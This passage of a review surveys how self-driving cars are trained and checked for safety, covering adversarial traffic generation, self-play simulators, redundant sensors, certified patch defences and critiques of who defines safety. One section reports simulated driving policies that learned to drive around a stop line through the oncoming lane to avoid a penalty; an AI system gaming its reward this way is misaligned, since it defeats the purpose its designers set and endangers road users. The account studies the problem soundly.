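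Feng, Zhu and colleagues tested their trained vehicle at Mcity, and the university reports a 90% improvement in its safety performance. The university's article doesn't name the baseline or specify whether the figure means 90% fewer crashes or a change in another measure, such as a combined safety score. It also gives the figure as "up to 90%" in one place. The summary by the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, also titled *Self-driving cars*, repeats the 90% without defining it.

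How safe the car became depends on how safe it was before training. If the figure refers to crashes, a car that used to crash 100 times as often as a human driver would still crash 10 times as often. The result supports training on near misses, but as reported it doesn't show the car's final level of safety or how much of the improvement came from the near misses.

### Training the opponent to leave a way out

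Mei and colleagues provide more detailed evidence with AlignADV, a method from June 2026 that tries to keep the opponent dangerous while removing crashes that nobody could avoid. It adds a condition to the opponent's usual goal of lowering the driving policy's expected reward J:

max over π in Π of J(π, scene) ≥ δ_safe

Π is the set of all possible driving policies and δ_safe is the minimum acceptable reward. The scenario must be solvable, meaning that at least one policy can get through it safely.

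Nobody can try every possible policy, so AlignADV uses a single rule-based expert as a substitute. The opponent's paths come from a motion predictor, as in CAT, and Mei and colleagues retrain this generator as follows:

1. Take a recorded scene and have the generator propose 32 paths for one opponent.
2. Let the expert drive the self-driving car against each path.
3. Label a path solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of its route.
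4. Pair a solvable path with an unsolvable one and mark the solvable one as preferred. If all the paths are unsolvable, prefer those on which the expert gets noticeably further. If all are solvable, leave the scene out.
5. Adjust the generator so that it proposes the preferred paths more often.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation, a technique that developers also use to tune language models. For each pair, it minimises:

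loss = −log σ( β · [ log(g(w)/g₀(w)) − log(g(l)/g₀(l)) ] )

The preferred path is w and the other is l. The retrained generator gives a path probability g, and the original generator gave it g₀. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which is 0.05 here, controls how far the generator may move from the original. At the start, g equals g₀ and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the solvable path and halves that of the unsolvable one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.659.

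Retraining reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the share of solvable ones from 96.05% to 99.87%. The opponents still came just as close as before. The average minimum time to collision, or how soon the vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course, went from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds. The paths also stayed about as varied.

Unavoidable crashes may have spoiled more of the training than the starting figure of 96% solvable implies. That figure appears to cover all the paths the generator proposed, since 606 unsolvable paths are 3.95% of 15,360, which is exactly 32 paths in each of 480 scenes. This would mean more than one unsolvable path per scene on average, and because CAT favours paths that are likely to end in a crash, it may well have chosen unsolvable ones much more than 4% of the time. Mei and colleagues don't report how often it chose them.

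### The curriculum and its results

AlignADV also orders training scenes by predicting how the current policy would perform in each one. Choosing scenes at random wastes time on those the policy can already handle, and the policy's past results in a scene soon go out of date as it improves.

The program records how the policy would steer and accelerate in 149 standard traffic situations. Mei and colleagues call this list of responses a behavioural fingerprint. A separate network uses the fingerprint and information about a scene to estimate p, the probability that the policy would get through that scene. The program then picks scenes with probability proportional to 1 − p, so a scene with a 30% chance of success (weight 0.7) is seven times as likely to be picked as one with a 90% chance (weight 0.1).

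The program updates these estimates every 25,000 training steps. It also creates new adversarial scenes increasingly often, reaching 90% of practice drives halfway through training. The predictor is right about 73% of the time overall, and 88.5% of the time in the tenth of cases where it is most confident of failure. The second figure is more important for finding hard scenes.

Mei and colleagues trained policies in MetaDrive on 382 recorded Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others. The table gives crash rates averaged over several training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

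| Training | Crashes, normal scenes | Crashes, adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 |
| CAT-style opponents | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
| Solvable opponents, random order | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
| Solvable opponents with curriculum | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

The full method crashed about a quarter less often than CAT-style training in normal scenes. It also completed more of the route, 79.3% compared with 75.7%, so it didn't avoid crashes by making less progress. Its crash rate fell below 16% after about 564,000 training steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT-style training.

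It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from making the scenes solvable. In normal scenes, the solvable opponents alone lowered the crash rate by 1.16 points, which is less than half the standard deviation between runs and corresponds to about one of the 98 test scenes. In adversarial scenes, they lowered it by 2.50 points, which is larger than the spread of either method. So the evidence that solvable opponents help is fairly good for adversarial traffic but weak for normal traffic, where most of the improvement came with the curriculum.

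However, the two parts may depend on each other. An unsolvable scene has a success probability of zero, so a curriculum that favours likely failures would pick it more often than any other. Removing such scenes could therefore matter much more with the curriculum than without it. Mei and colleagues tested the curriculum only with solvable opponents, so their results don't show whether this is true.

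### What counts as avoidable

AlignADV's expert is a questionable test of whether a driver could avoid a collision. Unlike any real car, it has access to every other vehicle's future positions, so it can start braking for a cut-in before there is any sign of one. It may therefore avoid some collisions that a car without this information could not.

In other ways the expert is too limited. It brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from threats behind if the road ahead is clear, but otherwise follows its lane. If the only escape is to swerve into an empty lane, the expert will probably crash and the scene will count as unsolvable, even though the formal definition of a solvable scene requires only that some policy could survive it. AlignADV may therefore discard scenes that would teach a car to swerve. STRIVE searches for a path around the crash instead of relying on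 one set of driving rules.

Zhu and colleagues use a simple time limit. They train an opponent that is rewarded for getting close to the car, with the maximum reward at a gap of 25 centimetres, and penalised for a collision. They reason that a safer car will let the opponent drive more aggressively without a crash, so the opponent's behaviour can measure the car's safety. They tested this on two simulated cars that differed only in how much space each tried to keep. As expected, the opponents trained against the more cautious car braked harder.

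The comparison excludes any situation with less than 0.2 seconds to a collision, on the grounds that the outcome would be the same whatever the opponent did. Many crashes that pass this test are still unavoidable in a single lane, where a car has no room to swerve. The simulated cars can brake at up to 6 m/s², so a car closing at 20 m/s on a vehicle that holds its speed needs a gap of about 33 metres to slow to that speed. It must start braking about 1.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle.

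Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, set limits on the opponent instead. Their generator, SAGE, requires the opponent to stay on the mapped road, because a path through a building is useless however dangerous it is. Among the remaining paths, it favors those that threaten the car most, with a penalty for unrealistic driving. It doesn't check whether the car could escape. A driver who drifts into the car from the next lane can be realistic and still leave it no way out. Mei, Nie and other researchers later tried to address this problem with AlignADV.

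SAGE does let the user adjust how aggressive the opponent is without retraining it. The researchers train one generator that favours realism and another that favours danger, then blend their internal weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_realistic + λ · θ_dangerous

With λ at 0.2, the opponent drives mostly like an ordinary motorist, and as λ approaches 1 it becomes much more aggressive. During training, SAGE starts with a low λ and few adversarial scenes and increases both as the policy improves. This probably removes some hopeless scenes early, when the policy is weakest, but it doesn't guarantee that the danger in later scenes is avoidable.

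Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on when the scene begins. The car in front may be able to prevent some rear-end collisions, although Mei and colleagues cite sudden ones from blind spots as practically unsolvable. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, perhaps partly because a car that brakes earlier and more gently gives the driver behind more time to react. If so, some crashes that are unavoidable in their last second were avoidable ten seconds earlier, and AlignADV's scenes last only nine seconds in total. A developer who filters out every crash with no last-second escape could remove cases in which the car should have driven differently long before the danger was obvious. Critics of test specifications ask who should decide which crashes to exclude.

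## The case for broad training and redundancy instead of targeted hardening

To harden a car against a danger, someone has to specify the danger first, such as a sticker of a certain size or a driver who cuts in. Some researchers and companies instead rely on training with a very wide variety of traffic, and on several independent safeguards to keep any one mistake from causing a crash. They expect this combination to help a car cope with surprises. In their view, training against chosen attacks uses computation and lowers accuracy to protect against dangers that may never occur, and leaves the car vulnerable to dangers that nobody specified.

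Most of the evidence comes from people who set out to build better drivers, not to argue against adversarial training.

### Learning to drive among copies

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a policy practises with copies of itself, as programs for chess and Go have done. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied it to driving on a very large scale. They worked at Apple, and their simulator is called Gigaflow. A single neural network drives everything that moves in it, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Training goes like this:

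1. Take one of eight maps, stretch, skew or mirror it, and scatter up to 150 road users over it at random.
2. Give each road user a random destination, size and set of priorities.
3. Let the network choose every road user's actions from what that road user can observe, which includes other vehicles' positions and speeds but not their goals.
4. Reward each one, according to its own priorities, for reaching its waypoints, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying red lights and driving smoothly.
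5. Update the network and repeat.

The random priorities produce the variety. A collision, for example, earns a road user this reward:

reward = −(α + 0.1v)

Here v is its speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, the most careful driver loses 4 points in a crash and the most reckless loses 1, the same amount a driver earns for reaching one waypoint. Some drivers therefore take big risks, and a rare few drive against traffic. In the simulator, up to 5% of road users are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at random moments.

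Unlike CAT's opponents, even the most reckless of these drivers loses points in a crash, and its behaviour isn't chosen to exploit the current policy's weaknesses. But Gigaflow still selects which experience to train on. In step 5, it discards about 80% of the data, the moments when the chosen action turned out almost exactly as well as the network predicted. This more than doubled the training speed. Dense reinforcement learning similarly drops uneventful steps.

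A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000. The scale seems to matter. In one test, several lanes of traffic had to merge into one around an obstruction, and all the vehicles merged reliably only after about 100 billion training steps, a tenth of the full run.

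### Results on outside benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without further training. The CARLA figures are averages over three sets of routes. nuPlan and Waymax use recorded real-world scenes, but the other vehicles follow simple rules to react to the car.

| Benchmark | Best earlier method | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 88.3 | 94.7 |
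| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | at most 94.3 | 99.2 |

Each earlier method was trained or hand-designed for the benchmark it was tested on, so this result is impressive for a policy trained without human driving data. CARLA is the least independent of the three tests, because Gigaflow's eight training maps came from CARLA. The Gigaflow team devised the formula for the Waymax score, but the collision rates used in it also favour Gigaflow, which collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for the best earlier method.

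The team also looked at every collision in the recorded scenes. Of the 187 in Waymax, they judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle swerved into the car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

In the simulated Gigaflow test, the driving policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The two numbers don't measure the same thing. Every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy with its priorities set to safe driving, and the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of inferring them from cameras or LiDAR. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about real roads will require work on perception and on moving the policy out of simulation.

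They also didn't train a comparable policy against a crash-seeking opponent, so their results show that broad training can work very well without one, but not whether adding one would help. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) objects that Gigaflow creates variety by changing rewards such as the collision penalty, which links differences in the drivers' behaviour to differences in how well they drive. It proposes steering self-play towards situations where the learner is uncertain, still without a separate opponent.

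### What copies don't teach

A policy trained only with copies of itself may learn behaviour that works only with those copies. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the resulting divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a car. Their networks' driving scores on the CARLA routes ranged from 17 to 30, against 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. The networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had not been trained on CARLA's maps, so the lower scores do not amount to a failed replication. The better network also hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

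The policy's faults are more informative than its scores. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. In 63 tests where a side road met a main road, no cars crashed, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. The policy had evidently learned its own convention for sharing a junction, which a human driver who expects the car on the side road to wait would not know. The policy also drove across in front of a walking pedestrian in 15% of crosswalk tests.

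Adding a small amount of human driving data to self-play can reduce collisions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a policy through self-play, penalizing it when it gave a low probability to actions that the imitation network assigned a high probability. In scenes with replayed human traffic, the rate at which the policy caused collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation method trained on 52 days of human driving. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the self-play policies still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

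Another of their comparisons supports broad training. Policies trained only against the replayed human traffic did even better in that traffic, with at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3%, but this specialisation made them worse at driving among copies of themselves, where the rates were 0.8% to 1.2%.

It is less clear that self-play itself is what helps. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car in a mix of recorded and rule-based traffic. Self-play showed no consistent advantage, even though its policies had twice as many training updates.

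More of the same experience also stops helping much. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy trained on 100 billion steps of self-play. Another billion steps raised its score on difficult interactive scenes only from 58.5 to 58.7 out of 100. The same budget, used partly to train on the policy's own failures, raised the score to 66.6. The program goes back to a point before a failure, retries the drive in five styles from cautious to aggressive, and keeps only the retries that succeed without causing new harm to other vehicles. The policy then learns to imitate those retries.

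The gain is weaker evidence for targeting than it appears, because most of it came from getting an overly hesitant car to finish its route. Additional ordinary self-play cut at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 2.17%, while CounterPlay cut them to 2.57%. CounterPlay had the lower rate when the policy was set to drive more aggressively. Targeted practice was therefore much better at getting the car to its destination, but in the car's normal driving style it was no better than broad practice at preventing at-fault crashes. Neither method used an opponent that was trying to make the car crash.

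### What companies say about their simulators

Waymo (2026) describes a simulator, the Waymo World Model, that generates the sensor data Gigaflow leaves out. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will look as time passes and the car acts. Waymo started with Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and adapted it to produce LiDAR readings as well as camera images.

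Starting from general video is meant to overcome the limits of the company's own records. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by then, but the company presumably had little data on events such as tornadoes. The announcement includes simulated drives past a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can change the weather with a written prompt, rearrange the road and the other road users, or replay a real drive with different decisions by the car. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

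Generating rare events is different from training against an adaptive opponent, which searches for situations the car currently handles badly. An engineer who requests a scene with an elephant gets one whether or not the car has trouble with elephants. Waymo's simulator could support an adaptive search, because it lets the user control how other road users behave, but Waymo doesn't say whether an algorithm ever chooses the scenarios. It also doesn't say how much of this material it uses to train the driving software and how much it uses only for testing. Its announcement mentions both preparing the car for rare situations and a more rigorous safety benchmark.

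Waymo also does not report how accurate the generated scenes are. It could check a simulated busy junction by comparing the LiDAR readings with real ones, but it has little or nothing to compare a simulated tornado with. Accuracy is therefore hardest to check in the scenes where a world model is most needed.

Industry-backed research papers are more explicit. CounterPlay, partly funded by Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, states that its program chooses scenes based on the policy's own failures and uses no adversary. Apple's Gigaflow paper states that nobody scripted its scenes. But both are simulation studies, and they don't show how any company trains the software in cars that carry passengers.

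### Independent checks on the road

Training can't remove every error, so the argument also covers how to limit the effects of those that remain. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, list redundant sensors and formal verification (mathematical proof that software obeys a rule) as ways to stop errors spreading through a modular car.

Redundant sensors are appealing because their miss rates multiply when their misses are unrelated. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, both will miss the same pedestrian 1 time in a million. No realistic amount of adversarial training would cut a single detector's miss rate a thousandfold.

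But multiplying the sensors' miss rates only works if their misses are unrelated. Suppose that in 1 encounter out of 10,000, heavy spray hides the pedestrian from both sensors. The car then misses about 101 pedestrians per million encounters instead of 1, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Engineers also have to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it will have the false alarms of both, but if it waits for both to agree, a fault in either one can make it miss a pedestrian.

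Checks over time rely on the same logic. A detector that misses an object in 10% of frames, at random, will miss it in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 times. Tracking software can fill in the missed frames, and some commercial cars remember a sign once they have recognised it. But the errors an attack causes are not random. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers fooled their classifier in most frames from a moving car, so a majority vote over those frames would also have been wrong.

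A rule-based safety layer checks the planner's output instead. The best-known set of rules comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, who published *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars* in 2017. One rule sets the smallest safe gap to the vehicle ahead:

gap = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

The car travels at speed v and the vehicle ahead at speed u. The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes at a deceleration of B. The car takes time ρ (rho) to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. Suppose v and u are both 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the car keeps that distance and the assumptions hold, it can't run into the vehicle ahead, however badly its neural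 networks plan or forecast.

The guarantee still depends on measuring the gap correctly. Under the strongest attack that Chen and colleagues ran on OpenPilot, a gap of 15 metres would have been measured as about 50 and would have satisfied the rule. A safety layer of this kind protects against bad decisions but not against bad perception, unless it gets its distances from a different sensor.

### A patch defence with a guarantee

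Some defences can prove that no patch up to a certain size will change a network's answer. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal presented in 2022, does this for image classifiers by covering up parts of the picture:

1. Choose a set of masks such that any patch of the permitted size lies completely under at least one of them.
2. Classify the picture once under each mask. If all the answers agree, accept that answer.
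3. If some answers differ from the majority, take each of those masks in turn, add every other mask on top of it, and classify again.
4. If a minority answer survives every second mask, accept it. Otherwise accept the majority answer.

The proof assumes that the network names the object correctly under every possible pair of masks when there is no patch. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely, and with that mask in place the network gives the right answer wherever the second mask goes. So if all the answers agree in step 2, they must be right. In step 3, a wrong minority answer can't survive, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and bring back the right answer, but a right minority answer does survive. The proof doesn't depend on what is printed on the patch, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

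On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, but it provably gave the right answer against any square patch covering 2% of the picture for only 62.1% of images. With a six-by-six grid of masks, the defence also needs 36 runs of the network instead of one, even for an unaltered picture, so a camera recording 30 frames a second would need 1,080 runs every second.

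The guarantee for a single patch doesn't cover several separate stickers like those on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign. It also applies to naming the object in a picture, while a car has to find many objects at once. A car on the road can't check whether a picture is one of the 62.1%, because the check requires the right answer.

### Knocking the sign over

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the most direct argument against targeted hardening. An attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign has no reason to compute a subtle pattern of stickers, because it is easier to cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or to knock it down. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning, and a knocked-over sign can't be read from any angle or in any light.

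A car has to cope with missing signs, because wind blows them down and some junctions lack signs they should have. It also has to cope with pedestrians whose T-shirts have road signs printed on them. If it can handle these situations, for example by slowing at any junction where cross traffic might appear, a fooled sign classifier does much less damage. Hardening the classifier won't make a car safe if it can't handle them.

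Gilmer and colleagues add that hardening can make things worse. An attacker could change nothing at all and simply wait for the network to make an ordinary mistake, and many of the defences they reviewed made ordinary mistakes more common. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen. If a defence gains G points of accuracy under attack and loses C points otherwise, it pays off only when the share of inputs under attack exceeds:

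C / (C + G)

Zhang and Wang's hardened detector gained 27.6 points under attacks on its labels but lost 24.1 on clean images. By a rough estimate, it would be worth using only if attackers had altered nearly half of the images the car saw. This tradeoff counts much less against Tu and colleagues' training with rooftop objects, which barely lowered the clean score.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested one of the best defences, Mądry and colleagues' hardened digit reader, which had withstood every attempt to beat it with small changes to each pixel. It got every image wrong when they altered only the background and left the digit plainly readable. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically within six tries.

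### Flaws that every car shares

The argument from simpler attacks works best for signs. An attacker can simply remove a stop sign, but removing a traffic cone or a parked car only clears the road. To make a car hit a solid object, an attacker has to leave the object in place and hide it from the sensors, as Cao and colleagues did by reshaping a traffic cone. Cruder ways to cause a crash, such as dropping something from a bridge, are different crimes with different risks for the attacker.

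That cone is also the main evidence against relying on redundancy. Its shape caused both the camera and LiDAR networks to miss it, so the two sensors didn't give the car two independent chances to detect it.

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the 2014 paper that explained adversarial examples and the 2018 critique, which includes his partial dissent. He argues that security depends not only on the number of errors but also on whether an error is easy to find, whether other models share it, and whether an attacker can repeat it reliably. The break-even formula above doesn't account for these factors, so it gives a mistake that someone can trigger at will the same weight as one that happens by chance.

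Goodfellow was writing about models in general, but the point matters especially for a fleet of cars that all run the same network. Human drivers make many mistakes, but they don't all misread the same sticker in the same way. A pattern that fools the network could work on every car in the fleet, and anyone with the file could print another copy. By contrast, a bag over a stop sign affects one junction, human drivers notice it too, and somebody will probably take it off within a day.

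The company also has an advantage here because it can send a correction to every car at once. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who moves second can collect examples of a fixed attack and train on them. But the company first has to discover the attack, and people may not notice a pattern that looks like graffiti until a car has driven through the junction. After the correction, an attacker with access to the updated network can start searching again.

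## The case against letting test specifications define safety

Gigaflow's designers scripted no scenes, but they still decided what to reward. Researchers who train on rooftop objects, cut-ins or near misses make similar decisions. Someone, usually the developer, has to define danger and success before a computer can train on them. Critics think this gives developers too much say over the safety of pedestrians, cyclists and other people who never agreed to the definitions.

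*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) makes the argument about AI systems in general. It uses "specification" to mean the definitions of a system's environment, sensors, controls, internal model and objective function (a formula for its goals). For a planner trained in a simulator, that covers the map, the traffic, what the car can sense and the reward. Such a specification can be sound engineering and still leave open whom the car is meant to serve, how anyone will judge it and who answers for its failures. The paper calls a description that also covers these matters a sociotechnical specification.

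### Why a formula can't settle what is safe

The word "safe" is vague in the same way as "heap". If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, it eventually stops being a heap, but no single grain seems to make the difference. Similarly, a car that passes a pedestrian at walking pace with three metres to spare is safe, and one that passes at 50 km/h with ten centimetres to spare is not, but nobody can say exactly where between these cases passing becomes unsafe.

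Dobbe and colleagues connect three philosophical accounts of vagueness to three ways of making AI safe. Epistemicists believe that a vague term has a sharp boundary but that people don't know where it is. Dobbe and colleagues match this view with preference learning, which infers what people want from what they do. Preference learning works poorly where behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it would mean surveillance. Someone who avoids a road because the traffic frightens them leaves no record of how much space they would want.

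Ontic incomparabilists believe that no description can capture everything that matters, and that people's values don't fit on a single scale. They tend to favour refusal, such as rejecting a facial recognition system outright. Refusal can stop a bad system, but it is unclear whether it can lead to a better one. Semantic indeterminists believe that a word means whatever a community agrees it means. Much research on fairness takes this approach by turning a community's concerns into measurable targets, but communities disagree, and someone still has to choose between their definitions.

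A car can learn from data how much space a pedestrian needs if people agree on the figure, but more data about the road won't produce a standard if they disagree. Dobbe and colleagues think that many questions about AI safety lack an agreed answer, and that a designer who treats them as gaps in the data ends up answering them alone.

The argument shows that we can use mathematics to apply a threshold consistently, but not to decide where to set it. It doesn't show that setting a threshold is a mistake. A 30 mph speed limit puts an exact number on a vague idea, and most people accept it, partly because a public body set it and can change it.

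Some of these decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which the options matter about equally but are so different that neither is better. For example, a car that waits for everyone who might want to cross helps pedestrians but delays the passengers on the bus behind it. Dobbe and colleagues extend Chang's idea from one person's decisions to those of groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

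They therefore want developers to set up channels for dissent, meaning feedback that challenges the terms of the specification. Residents surveyed on whether a robotaxi should brake earlier or later can't use their answers to object to its being on their street at all. They also want developers to keep open the option of not building a system if people continue to disagree about it.

### How a social risk becomes a technical criterion

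*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes how three research fields each narrowed a social danger to something they could calculate. AI safety began with the fear that very capable machines could cause human extinction, and much of its technical work is about whether a machine's programmed objective matches what people want. Research on fair machine learning began with concern about inequality, and researchers often compare acceptance or error rates between groups. Research on robots and vehicles that operate around people began with concern about accidents, and researchers try to prove mathematically that a machine will stay out of dangerous states.

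In the driving example, a planner changing lanes predicts how nearby drivers will probably react and chooses a fairly assertive manoeuvre. If those drivers behave unexpectedly, a separate safety check takes over to prevent a collision. This is useful, but it reduces the social question of how cars and people should share a road to whether they will collide.

Andrus and colleagues describe several "traps", first listed by other researchers, that follow from such narrowing. In the formalism trap, the mathematics misses part of the human context. For instance, people may judge a car's reliability by whether they can predict what it will do rather than by a proof that it is safe. In the ripple effect trap, designers overlook how a technology changes the society around it. Most technical researchers treat the effects of self-driving cars on traffic and roads as more features to model, without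 asking whether such cars should become the main way to travel.

The argument is a history of ideas supported by examples, and it doesn't measure how often narrow criteria cause harm. Andrus and colleagues also give a counterexample from engineering. Aircraft designers draw on a close knowledge of flight-deck procedures and air traffic control, so engineers can evidently use technical criteria without ignoring a machine's setting.

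### Featurization, optimization and integration

Dobbe and colleagues divide the decisions in a specification into three kinds. Featurization is the choice of what the system can represent, and a designer can get it wrong by leaving out something that matters or including it in a misleading form. Optimization is the choice of what counts as doing the task well. Integration covers what happens once the system is in use, including whether users, regulators and other affected people can oversee it.

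The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) illustrates featurization with hypothetical self-driving cars that decide when to enter a four-way stop by measuring only their distance from other vehicles. This is far easier to learn than reading people's eyes and gestures, but the cars couldn't detect the signal when a pedestrian looks at the driver's seat or another driver waves them through.

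If enough of these cars were on the road, people might have to adapt to them. Gilbert and colleagues quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, then on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, who proposed working with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI that can handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. They compare this to the way early motorists turned walking in the road into the offence of jaywalking. Asking people to change their behaviour isn't always wrong, and we already do it with traffic lights. The objection is that a company could force such a change through its choice of sensors and training data before anyone else has discussed it.

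When a system is optimized to meet a specification, meeting it may not be enough. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it works in its real setting. Dobbe and colleagues warn that developers may tune self-driving cars to features of a detailed simulation that real roads don't share. In a later example, cars trained through self-play in a simulated Tartu learned to drive around the stop line.

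The main question for integration is what people can do if they object. Dobbe and colleagues use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in a way that could change something). A robotaxi passenger can book a different taxi next time, but a pedestrian can exit only by staying off the street, so voice matters more to pedestrians than to passengers.

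### Half the deaths, twice the pedestrian deaths

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, who teaches law at the University of Miami, reach a similar conclusion from within safety engineering. They start with ISO 26262, a standard for the electronic systems in road vehicles, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under the standard, risk combines the probability and severity of physical harm to people, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable by society's moral concepts.

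That definition leaves plenty of room for public values, but Koopman and Widen say that carmakers typically list hazards, reduce each one to an acceptable level and then call the vehicle safe. A later standard, ISO 21448, also covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its requirements are incomplete. Companies also often argue that their cars are safe because they cause less harm overall than human drivers, an idea known as positive risk balance.

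Total road deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Koopman and Widen illustrate this with a hypothetical in which automation halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. The table applies their example to an invented region with 100 road deaths a year.

| Deaths per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

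If a self-driving system cut deaths by fifty a year but raised pedestrians' share of them from 20% to 80%, people inside vehicles would get nearly all the benefit, and people on foot would be in more danger. A developer who looked only at total deaths would still report a great success.

Koopman and Widen propose that safety should mean meeting a set of constraints, with a limit on overall risk as only one of them. A simple version for this example would be:

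total deaths ≤ L_total and pedestrian deaths ≤ L_ped

L_total and L_ped are the highest numbers that the affected people, or someone acting for them, will accept. If L_ped is 20, the automated fleet fails no matter how far the total falls. Other constraints needn't involve counting injuries. One proposed constraint would require a car to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the car's software calculates no risk of a collision.

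They also consider a car that rolls slowly through stop signs when the junction looks clear. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end crashes and made roads safer overall, they think people would find the risk unreasonable because the company had programmed its cars to break the law.

Koopman and Widen acknowledge that constraints may reduce a system's net benefit, and possibly even its net safety. In the invented region, banning the fleet would save 20 pedestrians a year, but 70 other people would die. Many would find the ban indefensible, and would prefer to deploy the cars and work on reducing the pedestrian deaths. The example is a convincing reason to look at who dies as well as how many, but it gives weaker support for treating any particular limit as absolute.

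### What a reward for progress and collisions decides

Most of these critics wrote before CAT appeared in 2023, and none of them analyses its reward. Gilbert and colleagues come closest in their white paper. They note that nobody has a perfect definition of driving, so designers reward cars for something measurable, such as not having accidents. They warn that a car may then do what the reward literally specifies but miss the purpose of driving. Applying the critique to adversarial training goes further than they did.

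CAT includes a collision penalty, η, and a feasible set of traffic for the opponent to choose from. A developer who used CAT to certify a car would also need a pass mark. The CAT experiments had none because they only compared crash rates.

The feasible set determines whose behaviour the car has to learn to handle. Suppose a developer added pedestrians as opponents and scored their paths the way CAT scores vehicle paths, by multiplying probability by crash likelihood. Someone stepping out at a crossing might have a probability of 0.1 and a crash likelihood of 0.2, for a score of 0.02. A wheelchair user forced onto the road by a van blocking the pavement might have a probability of only 0.001. Even if the car were certain to hit them, their score would be 0.001, so the opponent would still select the person at the crossing.

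There are good technical reasons to favour common behaviour in tests, but a movement can be rare in recorded traffic because the road is already too dangerous for the people who would make it. The developer may describe limiting tests to common behaviour as a matter of realism, but that limit also determines which people wait longest for protection.

The penalty sets an exchange rate between progress and harm. Suppose a car can cover 100 metres in the time left, or 80 if it waits for a pedestrian. The reward counts metres, and a crash ends the drive at once. If p is the chance of a crash when the car doesn't wait, then not waiting earns more on average whenever:

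(1 − p) · 100 − p · η > 80

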